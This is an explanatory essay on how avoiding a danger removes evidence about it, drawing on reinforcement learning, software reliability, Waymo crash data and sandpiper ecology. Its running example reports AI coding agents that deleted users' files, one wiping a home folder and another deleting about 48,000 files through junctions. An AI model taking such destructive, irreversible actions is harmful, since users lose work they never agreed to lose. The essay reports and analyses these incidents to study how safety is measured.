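# Why Safer Policies Produce Less Data About the Dangers They Avoid

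## How avoiding a danger removes the evidence about it

A person, program or institution that learns to avoid a danger also stops gathering information about it. This effect occurs in machine learning, medicine, lending and animal behaviour. It makes a good safety record hard to interpret, because the record can be clean either because the danger is small or because the danger is large and the system avoids it.

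A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. One of those commands, `rm -rf`, deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. This is usually harmless, since programmers often delete temporary folders, but it occasionally destroys someone's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists it among several destructive commands that an ordinary request such as "clean the folder" can lead to. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during a task. So during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for wanted behaviour, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone.

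Suppose that training of this kind works so well that an agent never runs the deletion command again. Its logs then contain no lost data, but they also contain no evidence of when the command would have been dangerous, which depends on details. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Most of the deletions happened when the agent had full access to the machine with no sandbox (a sealed-off environment) around it. The model tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder by mistake. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, another agent was rebuilding a test environment when it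 mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, for ordinary folders. It followed them into live files and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes. People learned about both conditions only because an agent ran a deletion.

### Policies, exposure and weighted records

A policy is the rule a person, program or institution uses to choose actions in each situation. A failure here is the loss of data that the user wanted to keep, and exposure is the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, so it depends heavily on the unit chosen. If an agent deletes a folder in one task out of a thousand, and one deletion in twenty destroys something valuable, its failure rate is 5 per 100 deletions, or 5 per 100,000 tasks. Only the rate per deletion measures how risky the delete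 command is.

People often want to use the records of one policy to predict the results of another. The policy in force when the data came in is the logging policy, and the one whose results they want to know is the target policy. The standard tool for getting from one to the other is a weighting identity:

average of f(x) under p = average of f(x) × p(x)/q(x) under q

Here x is an observation, such as a task together with the command the agent chose. The function f(x) is the quantity to average, say 1 if the user lost data and 0 if not. The records come from the distribution q, and p is the distribution of interest. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. The identity holds because an observation appears in the records with frequency q(x), and multiplying by the ratio turns that frequency into p(x).

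Say an agent has handled 1,000 similar tasks. It chose at random, deleting the old files in 10% of the tasks and moving the files to the trash in the other 90%. Users lost data in 5 of the 100 deletions and 9 of the 900 moves. The target policy would choose each action half the time.

- Deletions: 5 losses × 0.50/0.10 = 25
- Moves to the trash: 9 losses × 0.50/0.90 = 5

That makes 30 losses per 1,000 tasks, or 3%, where the raw record shows 1.4%.

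The calculation requires the logging policy to have sometimes taken every action that the target policy might take, a condition called coverage, overlap or support. If the agent never deleted anything, q is zero for deletions, so the weight has a zero in its denominator, and the record contains no deletion losses to weight. Thin coverage is nearly as bad. If the agent had deleted files in only one task in a thousand, the weight on a deletion would be 500. About nineteen in twenty such records would contain no loss from a deletion and would give an estimate of the target policy's failure rate near 0.5%. Almost all the others would give an estimate near 50%. The estimates would average 3%, the correct rate, but hardly any of them would be close to it.

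### Four places where the evidence goes missing

The loss of evidence begins in training, where a learning system that stops visiting a danger has fewer and fewer examples from which to learn where the danger lies. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "safety paradox". The agent it studies relies on an estimate of whether it can stay within its safety limits indefinitely from a given situation. A safer policy produces fewer violations, which makes the estimate worse, and the policy trained on that estimate then gets worse too. The paper contrasts this with the familiar problem of rare rewards, where an agent finds more reward as it improves. It proves that an upper bound on the estimate's error rises as violations become rarer. The actual error could stay below this rising bound, so the proof doesn't establish how fast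 any particular system will deteriorate.

Evaluating whether the coding agent could safely delete files more often requires records of those additional deletions. The cautious agent has none, so its data don't meet the coverage condition. Similarly, a bank never observes whether the loan applicants it turned down would have repaid, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

When failures are rare, testing often finds none. A test of 1,000 tasks would show no lost data 37% of the time if the agent lost data on one task in 1,000, and about 90% of the time if it lost data on one in 10,000. Researchers on automated driving, who can log enormous distances without recording an informative crash, call this problem the curse of rarity.

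Once the agent is in use, its operator hears mainly about what people choose to report. Sottiaux's account of the deleted files rested on "a handful of reports". A user who restored the folder from a backup ten minutes later may have told nobody. Such an event is a near miss, meaning that it could have caused harm but did not. As outright losses become rarer, near misses make up more of the remaining evidence.

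These gaps do not always occur together. A tester can run the deletion command repeatedly on a disposable copy of a disk, even if the deployed agent never runs it, and collect some of the data missing from the deployment logs. How well the results apply to real machines depends on whether the copy includes the junctions and redefined variables that caused problems there.

### Rare in the world and rare through avoidance

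Two agents could each have lost data in 5 out of 100,000 tasks for different reasons. One runs a deletion command in every task, and the command goes wrong in 5 of every 100,000 runs. The other is more cautious and runs it in only one task in a thousand, but it goes wrong in one run out of twenty. If their operators then let both agents use the command in every task, the first would still lose data in 5 of every 100,000 tasks, while the cautious agent would lose data in 5,000.

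The harm per task is how often the policy takes the risky action multiplied by how often that action fails. A count of failures determines this product but not either factor, so a low count can mean that the action rarely fails or that the policy rarely takes it. Changing the policy makes little difference if the action rarely fails, but if harm was rare only because the policy avoided the action, it returns as soon as the policy changes.

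Ecologists have had to make the same distinction. The western sandpiper is a small shorebird that flies south along the Pacific coast of North America from midsummer, mostly ahead of the migrating peregrine falcons that hunt it. *Seasonal and inter-annual variation in exposure to peregrines* uses the term "inherent danger", from earlier work by Creel and colleagues, for the mortality that predators would inflict on the journey if the birds did nothing to avoid them. Actual mortality is lower because the birds do a great deal to avoid predators, so a count of dead sandpipers would be a poor measure of how dangerous the falcons are.

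The study instead counted falcons, using about 1,100 one-hour surveys at the Fraser River estuary in British Columbia between 1986 and 2002. It expressed the number of peregrines seen each day as a share of the October level. In an average year, this index is 0.12 on the date by which half the adult sandpipers have passed through, and 0.67 about a month later, when half the juveniles have. An adult that delayed for a month would meet between five and six times as many falcons.

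The sandpipers might leave early for some other reason, such as food, and according to the study, the seasonal pattern alone is not a stringent test. But food at the estuary holds steady or increases from July to August, so hunger does not explain the early departure. Also, in years when spring comes early and the falcons arrive sooner, female sandpipers cut their breeding short and leave up to eight days earlier than they otherwise would.

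The semipalmated sandpiper may show what happens when avoidance stops working. *Danger, Risk and Anti-Predator Behavior* (Ydenberg, Tavera and Lank, 2022) compares this species, which uses the Atlantic flyway, with the related western sandpiper on the Pacific side. Peregrines have become more common on both coasts since the mid-1970s. Pacific peregrines also migrate, and western sandpipers can avoid them by adjusting their speed, timing and route. On the Atlantic side, peregrines introduced by people established breeding populations in the 1980s at the places where sandpipers stop to feed, so migrating early does not avoid them. Two independent studies found substantially lower survival in semipalmated sandpipers than in western ones, and Ydenberg and colleagues hypothesise that deaths on migration have risen. The link to falcons is also still a hypothesis, but it fits the distinction between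 danger and risk well. The survival of western sandpipers alone would have been a poor basis for predicting trouble on the Atlantic coast.

Falcon counts are useful because they do not depend on what the sandpipers do. The operator of a coding agent could collect similar data, for instance by logging which files each declined deletion would have affected. The log would show how often those deletions would have affected live data, but not how often a user would have minded.

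### The hot stove effect

Besides removing information, avoidance pushes beliefs in a particular direction. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either. They used it to explain why people and organisations so often look averse to risk and change, which is usually attributed to temperament or culture. They argued that anyone who repeats what worked and drops what did not will end up biased against options that happened to start badly.

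A learner who overestimates the danger of an option avoids it, and so gets no further experience that could correct the mistake. If the learner had underestimated the danger instead, they would have kept using the option, and further experience would have corrected them.

A small example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose an option fails 10% of the time and many learners each try it once. Those who see a failure conclude that the option always fails, and they quit. The rest keep trying it until they know the true rate. One learner in ten ends up believing the failure rate is 100% and the other nine believe it is 10%, so the average belief is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10% = 19%, nearly twice the true rate. For a true rate r, the average belief is 2r − r², which is almost double r when r is small. This happens even though nobody misread the data. The learners who are wrong drew the obvious conclusion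 from one trial and, having quit, get no further data that could correct it.

A second chance makes a large difference. If each learner who sees a failure tries once more, and quits only after failing again, just one in a hundred gives up and the average belief falls to 10.9%. This requires a tenth of the learners to make one more risky attempt, which is well worth it when a failure means a bad restaurant meal but hard to ask for when it means another wiped home folder.

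In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) shows that the bias arises even when a learner samples an option less after a poor start rather than avoiding it completely, a result first presented in 2020. Denrell works with payoffs, so pessimism about an option means underestimating its payoff. In the main example, the true average payoff is zero, with a standard deviation of one. The learner takes two observations, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative, and averages them all. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners finish below zero.

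Two of these learners show why. One starts with an average of +1 and takes ten further observations, worth zero on average, which bring its average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. The other starts at −1 and takes only one further observation, also worth zero on average, which brings its average up to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but the bad ones keep more weight in the final average. Denrell proves that the bias has the same direction for any payoff distribution, provided that the further sample grows steadily with the early average. The bias shrinks as samples grow, and it reverses when people sample more after bad results than after good ones. An operator who investigates a command intensively after each accident, and ignores it otherwise, could therefore end up too optimistic about it.

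Denrell also considers more sophisticated learners, Bayesians who start with a correct prior distribution over how good such options are and update it by the rules of probability. Their beliefs show no bias when averaged over all learners, but most learners still finish below the prior average. In simulations with the same sampling rule, 53.4% did so with moderate noise and 57.7% when the noise had five times the variance, whereas a sample size fixed in advance would have given 50%.

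A version with failure rates shows how the two seemingly contradictory findings can both be true. Suppose true failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Each learner knows this spread, faces one option, and quits if the first try fails. Half the learners see a failure and correctly estimate their option's failure rate at 67%. The other half continue and learn their option's true rate, which exceeds 50% for a quarter of them. In all, 62.5% of the learners believe that their option fails more than half the time, although the average estimate is exactly 50%. Most of these pessimists hold a moderate belief based on one trial, while the smaller group of optimists all know their option's true failure rate, which for some is close to zero.

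Knowing about the problem does not remove it. Le Mens and Denrell (2011) show that systematic errors can arise even when people process their information perfectly and know how their sample came about, provided they care about the outcomes of their trials as well as the information. Anyone whose own files are at stake cares about both. A careful statistician can attach an appropriate margin of error to a belief based on one bad trial, but narrowing that margin takes more trials.

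### When the danger is underestimated instead

Trained agents can both overestimate and underestimate danger. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) report that existing methods for safe exploration often produce overly conservative policies, as one would expect from the hot stove effect. Their method refines the agent's estimates of danger in regions where it has little data, and it cut safety violations by about 40% while keeping rewards competitive or better. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trace many of the violations during training to agents that underestimate the future danger of their situation. They address this by adding a memory that stores dangerous experiences.

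Whether the danger is overestimated or underestimated depends largely on what happens to the estimate once the avoidance begins. A written rule against rm -rf that is too strict stays too strict until somebody repeals it. An estimate inside a neural network is less stable, because training on harmless commands adjusts many of the same parameters, and the network can gradually lose what it learned about the harmful one. Simple record-keeping can also produce an underestimate. Suppose a dashboard shows the share of tasks that ended in data loss over the past 90 days. The agent stops deleting files after an accident in January, and by May the dashboard shows zero. An operator who lifts the restriction because of that figure has underestimated the command's danger.

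Early luck can also hide a danger, because most short trials of an option that rarely fails contain no failures. At a failure rate of 1%, a learner who tries an option ten times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Such a learner will keep using the option, so it will eventually see a failure and correct its mistake, after about a hundred uses on average. That is tolerable if the failure is a lost temporary file, but if it is a deleted production database, the learner discovers the danger by causing the accident everyone hoped to avoid.

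Denrell and March had already noticed that reducing one of these errors increases the other. In their models, learning that is slower, less precise or less reliably recalled weakens the bias against risky options, because early bad outcomes have less influence. The same changes make the learner more likely to persist with options that are in fact bad. A coding agent that remembers every bad experience with deletion will refuse some harmless requests indefinitely, but if those memories fade, it will again delete files in cases where it had been right to stop.

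## What a record with few or no failures shows

Suppose the coding agent has completed a million tasks and no user has lost any data. This record rules out only failure rates so high that a loss would almost certainly have happened by now.

### The rule of three

If every task has the same probability p of failing, and the result of one task has no bearing on another, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of:

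(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After a million tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million. If people then used the agent a billion times a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean 3,000 failures a day. One failure among the million tasks would raise the bound to 4.7 per million, and two would raise it to 6.3, so a record with one or two failures supports much the same conclusions as one with none.

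A bound on the danger of the delete command itself uses the number of deletions as n, not the number of tasks. If the agent deleted a folder in only 1,000 of its million tasks, the bound is 3 losses per 1,000 deletions, and if it never deleted anything, there is no bound.

### Why safer systems take longer to measure

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

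Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below some limit. A count of x failures varies by chance by about √x, so its 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the count. A 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 failures, however rare they are. An agent that loses data once in 10,000 tasks takes about 960,000 tasks to produce that many, and a version ten times safer takes about 9.6 million. For autonomous vehicles with rates like those of human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculated that this precision would take 51 million miles for crashes, 125 million for injuries and 8.8 billion for deaths. They concluded that "as autonomous vehicles perform better, it becomes harder" to assess them accurately.

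Showing that a system beats a known benchmark takes less data when the margin is wide. A fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. It would need 215 billion miles if the rate were only 5% lower and, by the same calculation, roughly 1.1 billion if the rate were half that of human drivers.

### How much depends on the prior

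The 95% in these bounds is how often a worse system would fail the test, not the probability that the system is safe. Calculating that probability requires a prior distribution over failure rates. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the prior plausibility of each rate by the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the record.

The chance of completing a million tasks without a failure is 5% if the failure rate is 3 per million, 37% at 1 per million, 90% at 1 per 10 million and 99.9% at 1 per billion. A clean record of that length therefore counts heavily against a rate of 3 per million but hardly distinguishes 1 per 10 million from 1 per billion, though they differ by a factor of a hundred. Any strong preference between those two rates has to come from the prior. A flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, gives a 95% upper bound of 3 per million, the same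 as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, puts more weight on very low rates and gives 1.9 per million. The average rate is 1 per million under the flat prior and 0.5 per million under the Jeffreys prior.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that, with a flat prior, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million.

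They also asked what an observer would have to believe before the same test to conclude afterward that the program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer first gives it a 46% chance, so 1,000 hours of flawless operation raise the figure by only four percentage points.

### The case against proving very low rates by testing

Aircraft controls and similar systems have to meet much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that software have at most one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait about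 114 years.

Even if engineers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, reaching the target can take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure probability had fallen from 98% per input to under 0.1% as programmers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one command and control system they analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

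Redundancy may not solve the problem, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two fail together, the system would fail about 3 times in a trillion runs if those failures were independent. But Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would allow. Testing can't easily establish independence, because simultaneous failures could be common enough to ruin the estimate and still not appear in a century of tests. The same problem applies to a coding agent with a separate filter that checks its commands. If each misses one dangerous deletion in a thousand, the pair will miss one in a million only if the unusual folder that causes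 the agent's mistake is no more likely than any other to cause one in the filter.

These arguments apply less strictly to software that runs quickly and cheaply. A million copies would accumulate 10 billion hours in about 14 months, and Butler and Finelli accept that testing a slow system at high speed can make even their targets feasible to verify. They add that someone has to determine whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If the software deleted a folder, for example, someone would have to find out whether the user wanted its contents. Accelerated simulation can reduce the number of runs needed, but the simulated failures have to resemble real ones.

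Littlewood and Strigini advised designing systems that don't need software to be that reliable. They cite guidelines for British nuclear plants under which designers may not assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection, much as a backup protects users from a coding agent's mistakes.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

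Littlewood and Strigini left open the possibility that strong prior evidence could make up for a short test, if someone could justify it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) respond with conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only part of a prior. An assessor might be 90% confident that a self-driving car meets its design goal but have no view on how plausible each particular failure rate is. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

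In the worst case for a clean record, the 90% probability is all on a failure rate exactly at the goal, g, and the other 10% is just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to rule out. This is because, among rates above p, a clean record is the weakest evidence against those closest to it. After n clean miles, the odds in favour of the goal have grown by a factor of about e^(n(p − g)).

In their example, the goal is a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim is only that the car is no worse than a human. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence in the claim means roughly doubling those odds to 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9, must multiply them by 171, and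 needs 476 million miles without a death.

The saving depends on justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately, and on how often similar systems turned out to have no faults. Littlewood and Strigini's paper gives a formula for an assessor with no other information. If a method has succeeded in all of n past projects, the assessor should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90%, but only if someone first established that all eight products had met goals this strict. Miles without a failure also never support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

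After even one failure, the conservative method requires many more miles than a flat prior does. Supporting a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death takes 1.15 billion miles with a flat prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method and 90% prior confidence. In the method's worst case, cars that meet the goal have a death rate near zero, so a single death is strong evidence that these cars don't meet it.

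A cautious prior doesn't make up for poor records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that count a safety monitor's errors without distinguishing needless interventions from missed dangers. They found that even a conservative analysis of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

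### What Waymo's record can establish

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is slightly less than the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, and it isn't enough to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance and would have none 5.2% of the time. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of 95% confidence, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and Waymo's analysis does not. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference.

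Waymo does have enough data on crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. Its cars had 3 of these crashes, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles was for detecting a 20% improvement in a rarer outcome, and a difference this large takes far fewer miles to detect. Waymo's own rate remains uncertain, since a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. If the human figure is exact, that range corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

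Waymo also breaks down the crashes in which an airbag deployed in any of the vehicles involved:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 241 | 12 | 95% fewer |
| Front-to-rear | 57 | 34 | 41% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 | 100% fewer |
| Secondary crash | 30 | 19 | Not significant |
| Lateral | 23 | 3 | 87% fewer |
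| Head-on | 13 | 9 | Not significant |
| All others | 9 | 2 | 79% fewer |

The evidence is strongest for intersections, where both the number of expected crashes and the difference are large. For single-vehicle crashes, by the rule of three, the long-run average could be as high as 3 where human drivers would have had 54, so the reduction is probably at least 94%. The 9 head-on crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 4 to 17, which includes the human figure of 13, so Waymo's cars may or may not be better than people at avoiding them. The evidence is stronger for injuries to people outside cars. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65.

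Waymo's record in a single city shows how little a small clean record can mean. In the Atlanta area, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles, which its data show as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes on average over that distance, and none 15% of the time.

A record with few crashes can't be interpreted without a count of miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, notes that companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate how often their cars crash.

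### Related trials and changing conditions

All these calculations treat each mile or task as a separate trial of the same system under the same conditions. Suppose the coding agent's million tasks were 1,000 runs on each of 1,000 computers, and whether a deletion goes wrong depends only on the computer's setup. The agent has then had only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3 per 1,000 computers instead of 3 per million tasks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) handles weaker dependence between runs by adding a second unknown to the conservative method, the probability that a run fails when the previous run failed.

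Changed conditions can make a long record irrelevant. Pointers called junctions led one agent to delete 48,000 files. A million clean tasks on computers without junctions would show nothing about how an agent handles them. When the new conditions look easier than the old, some of the evidence carries over, though perhaps less than expected. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that was tested in winter and will next drive in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

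### What an update does to the record

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. An update would then reset n to zero. Littlewood and Strigini justify such caution by noting that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be.

Discarding the whole record after a small update is wasteful, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of it an assessor can still use. Suppose version A of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles from their earlier example. An assessor certain that version B is no less safe can make the same claim for B with no further driving. If the assessor is 99% certain, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% certainty it needs about 170 million.

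The last figure is more than twice what version A needed with no earlier record. The assessor started with 90% confidence that A met the design goal, but has only 80% confidence that B is no worse than A. If A's record grows long enough, it starts to count against B, because the worst case is then that A is nearly perfect and B is not.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases. The company says that dividing the miles by release would leave too little data for each, and it relies on separate tests to decide whether a new release is ready. Its crash record therefore shows the fleet's average performance over several years, weighted towards recent releases because the fleet has grown. A fault in the newest release would barely affect that average.

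Coding agents can rebuild a record much faster. At a billion tasks a day, a new version would complete its first million in under 90 seconds, but any failures would affect its users. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a procedure for agents that modify their own configuration, since each change could otherwise make their safety record out of date. Each modification must pass a new comparison with the existing version and then a limited release before it becomes permanent. The evidence for this procedure so far comes from a simplified simulation. If an operator released an update to 1% of a billion daily tasks, a day without failures would give an upper bound of 3 failures per 10 million tasks.

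## Training a system whose failures are disappearing

A coding agent in training needs failures as examples of what to avoid, whereas an assessor needs them to estimate how often the agent fails. As failures become rare, the agent can forget a danger it had learned about or misjudge how close it is to one.

### An agent that forgets its catastrophes

*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) described the forgetting in the deep Q-network, or DQN, then a basic method of reinforcement learning. A DQN is a neural network that estimates, for each action, the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The network can forget because its estimates share parameters, whereas a table with a separate entry for each estimate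 would not forget.

Once the agent avoids catastrophes, further training on its own new data does nothing to preserve what it learned about the danger, and the policy can drift back towards it. Storing every past experience does not prevent this, because catastrophes become a shrinking share of the stored data. Suppose an agent has 1,000 catastrophes in its first 100,000 steps and then takes 10 million safe ones. After the first 100,000 steps, a random training batch of 256 steps contains two or three catastrophes on average, but by the end only about one batch in forty contains any.

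Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to expose the problem. A player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1, and each turn moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward for each turn equals the position, so it is highest near the top, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and the episode ends. The best policy is to move right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN soon found a nearly optimal threshold. But as training continued, it alternated between that policy and one that moved right from every position and fell off. Every network settled at a constant rate of catastrophes per turn, which more training did not reduce.

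Their remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to recognise danger. After each catastrophe, the program adds the last few states before it to a list of danger states and the earlier states of that episode to a list of safe ones. The second network trains on batches taken half from each list, so it keeps seeing danger however rarely the agent now fails. Its output, F, is a probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of moves. The DQN then trains towards a reduced target:

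reward + highest estimated value in the next state − λ × F(next state)

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, with λ at 40 and a warning distance of five moves, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

The warning distance matters a great deal. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With a short warning distance, some agents with intrinsic fear had only a few hundred over millions of steps. In the unsuccessful runs, the second network gave its warning exactly five moves before the pole fell, too late to prevent the fall. Lipton and colleagues therefore widened the distance to 20 moves. The results in video games were more mixed. In Seaquest, where a diver shoots fish, agents with intrinsic fear died about as often as agents without it but scored much higher.

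The method needs a program that can recognise a catastrophe after it happens, and it needs danger to build up over several moves. Lipton and colleagues warn that it might fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state. A deletion command is close to being such an action. If an agent redefines the home folder's variable before deleting anything, a danger predictor has an earlier step to detect, but there may be no such step if the agent mistakes a junction for a folder.

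### The constraint decay function

The safety paradox that Yang and colleagues describe would affect even an agent that never forgot anything. It concerns how accurately a learner can estimate its distance from the next violation when violations are scarce. They measure this distance with the constraint decay function:

F(x) = average of γ^N

Here x is a situation and N is the number of steps until the policy, starting from x, first breaks a safety rule. For the coding agent, N would be the number of commands until it first destroys a file the user wanted. The discount γ is slightly below 1. F equals 1 if the agent is breaking the rule now and 0 if it never will. With γ at 0.99, F is 0.90 for a violation certain to happen in 10 steps and 0.37 for one certain to happen in 100.

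A situation is feasible if no violation can ever follow from it, which means that F is exactly 0. Neural networks rarely output an exact zero, so Yang and colleagues' program accepts any value up to 0.1. Their experiments used a discount of 0.97, so the program would count a situation as feasible even if a violation were certain to happen 76 steps later.

The simplest way to estimate F is to run the policy K times from the same situation and average γ^N over the runs. Their first theorem limits the average error of this estimate, as a fraction of the true F:

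average relative error ≤ |ln γ| × σ/√K + (ln γ)² × σ²/γ^μ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N. In the first term, σ/√K is the usual sampling error of an average over K runs, and |ln γ| converts an error in steps into an error in F. With γ at 0.99, one step changes F by about 1%. The second term accounts for the curvature of γ^N, which makes the average of γ^N differ from γ raised to the average N. This term grows with the variance σ², and with μ because γ^μ shrinks as the violation gets further away. Extra runs do not reduce it because it does not contain K.

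According to the second theorem, a safer policy's σ is at least as large as that of a less safe policy. One policy is safer than another if, in every situation considered, its next step is no more likely to move towards a violation. A policy that heads straight for a violation takes nearly the same number of steps every time, but the number varies widely for a policy that often turns back. The theorem requires these situations to be far from a violation, and each step to have at least an even chance of moving closer. It also assumes that no step can change the distance by more than a fixed amount, and that the time the agent takes to cover the first stretch is only weakly related to the time it takes to cover the rest.

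Together, the theorems show that the limit on the error rises as the policy gets safer. Both apply only to situations where a violation is eventually certain, because otherwise N has no finite average. They also assume complete runs, whereas practical algorithms update the estimate for one situation from the estimate for the next. Yang and colleagues argue that the extra variance carries over to these algorithms, but the theorems don't cover them.

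### A walk that starts ten steps from the edge

A one-dimensional random walk shows how far the limit can be from the actual error. The walker starts 10 steps from a cliff edge and moves one step at a time, towards the edge with probability p and away from it otherwise. To reach the edge, it has to gain one step ten times over. Each gain takes 1/(2p − 1) moves on average, with a variance of 4p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)³. The ten gains are independent, so their means and variances add. (Yang and colleagues' appendix multiplies the variance by 10² instead of 10, which makes it ten times too large here but does not change the direction of the result.)

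With γ at 0.99 and 100 walks, the figures are:

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps to the edge | 12.5 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of steps | 2.7 | 34.6 |
| True value of F | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Theorem's limit on the relative error | 0.35% | 23.5% |
| Actual relative standard error | 0.26% | 2.7% |

The actual error rises tenfold and the theorem's limit almost seventyfold. The limit is 23.5% at p = 0.6, and 20 percentage points of that come from the term that does not contain K, so a million walks would still leave the limit at about 20%. They would bring the actual error down to 0.03%. The paradox does occur in this example, but it is much milder than the theorem allows, and more data would fix it.

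Those data take longer to collect, though. A hundred walks take about 1,250 steps at p = 0.9 and 5,000 at p = 0.6. An agent limited to 1,250 steps would complete about 25 walks at p = 0.6, and its error would be 5.3%.

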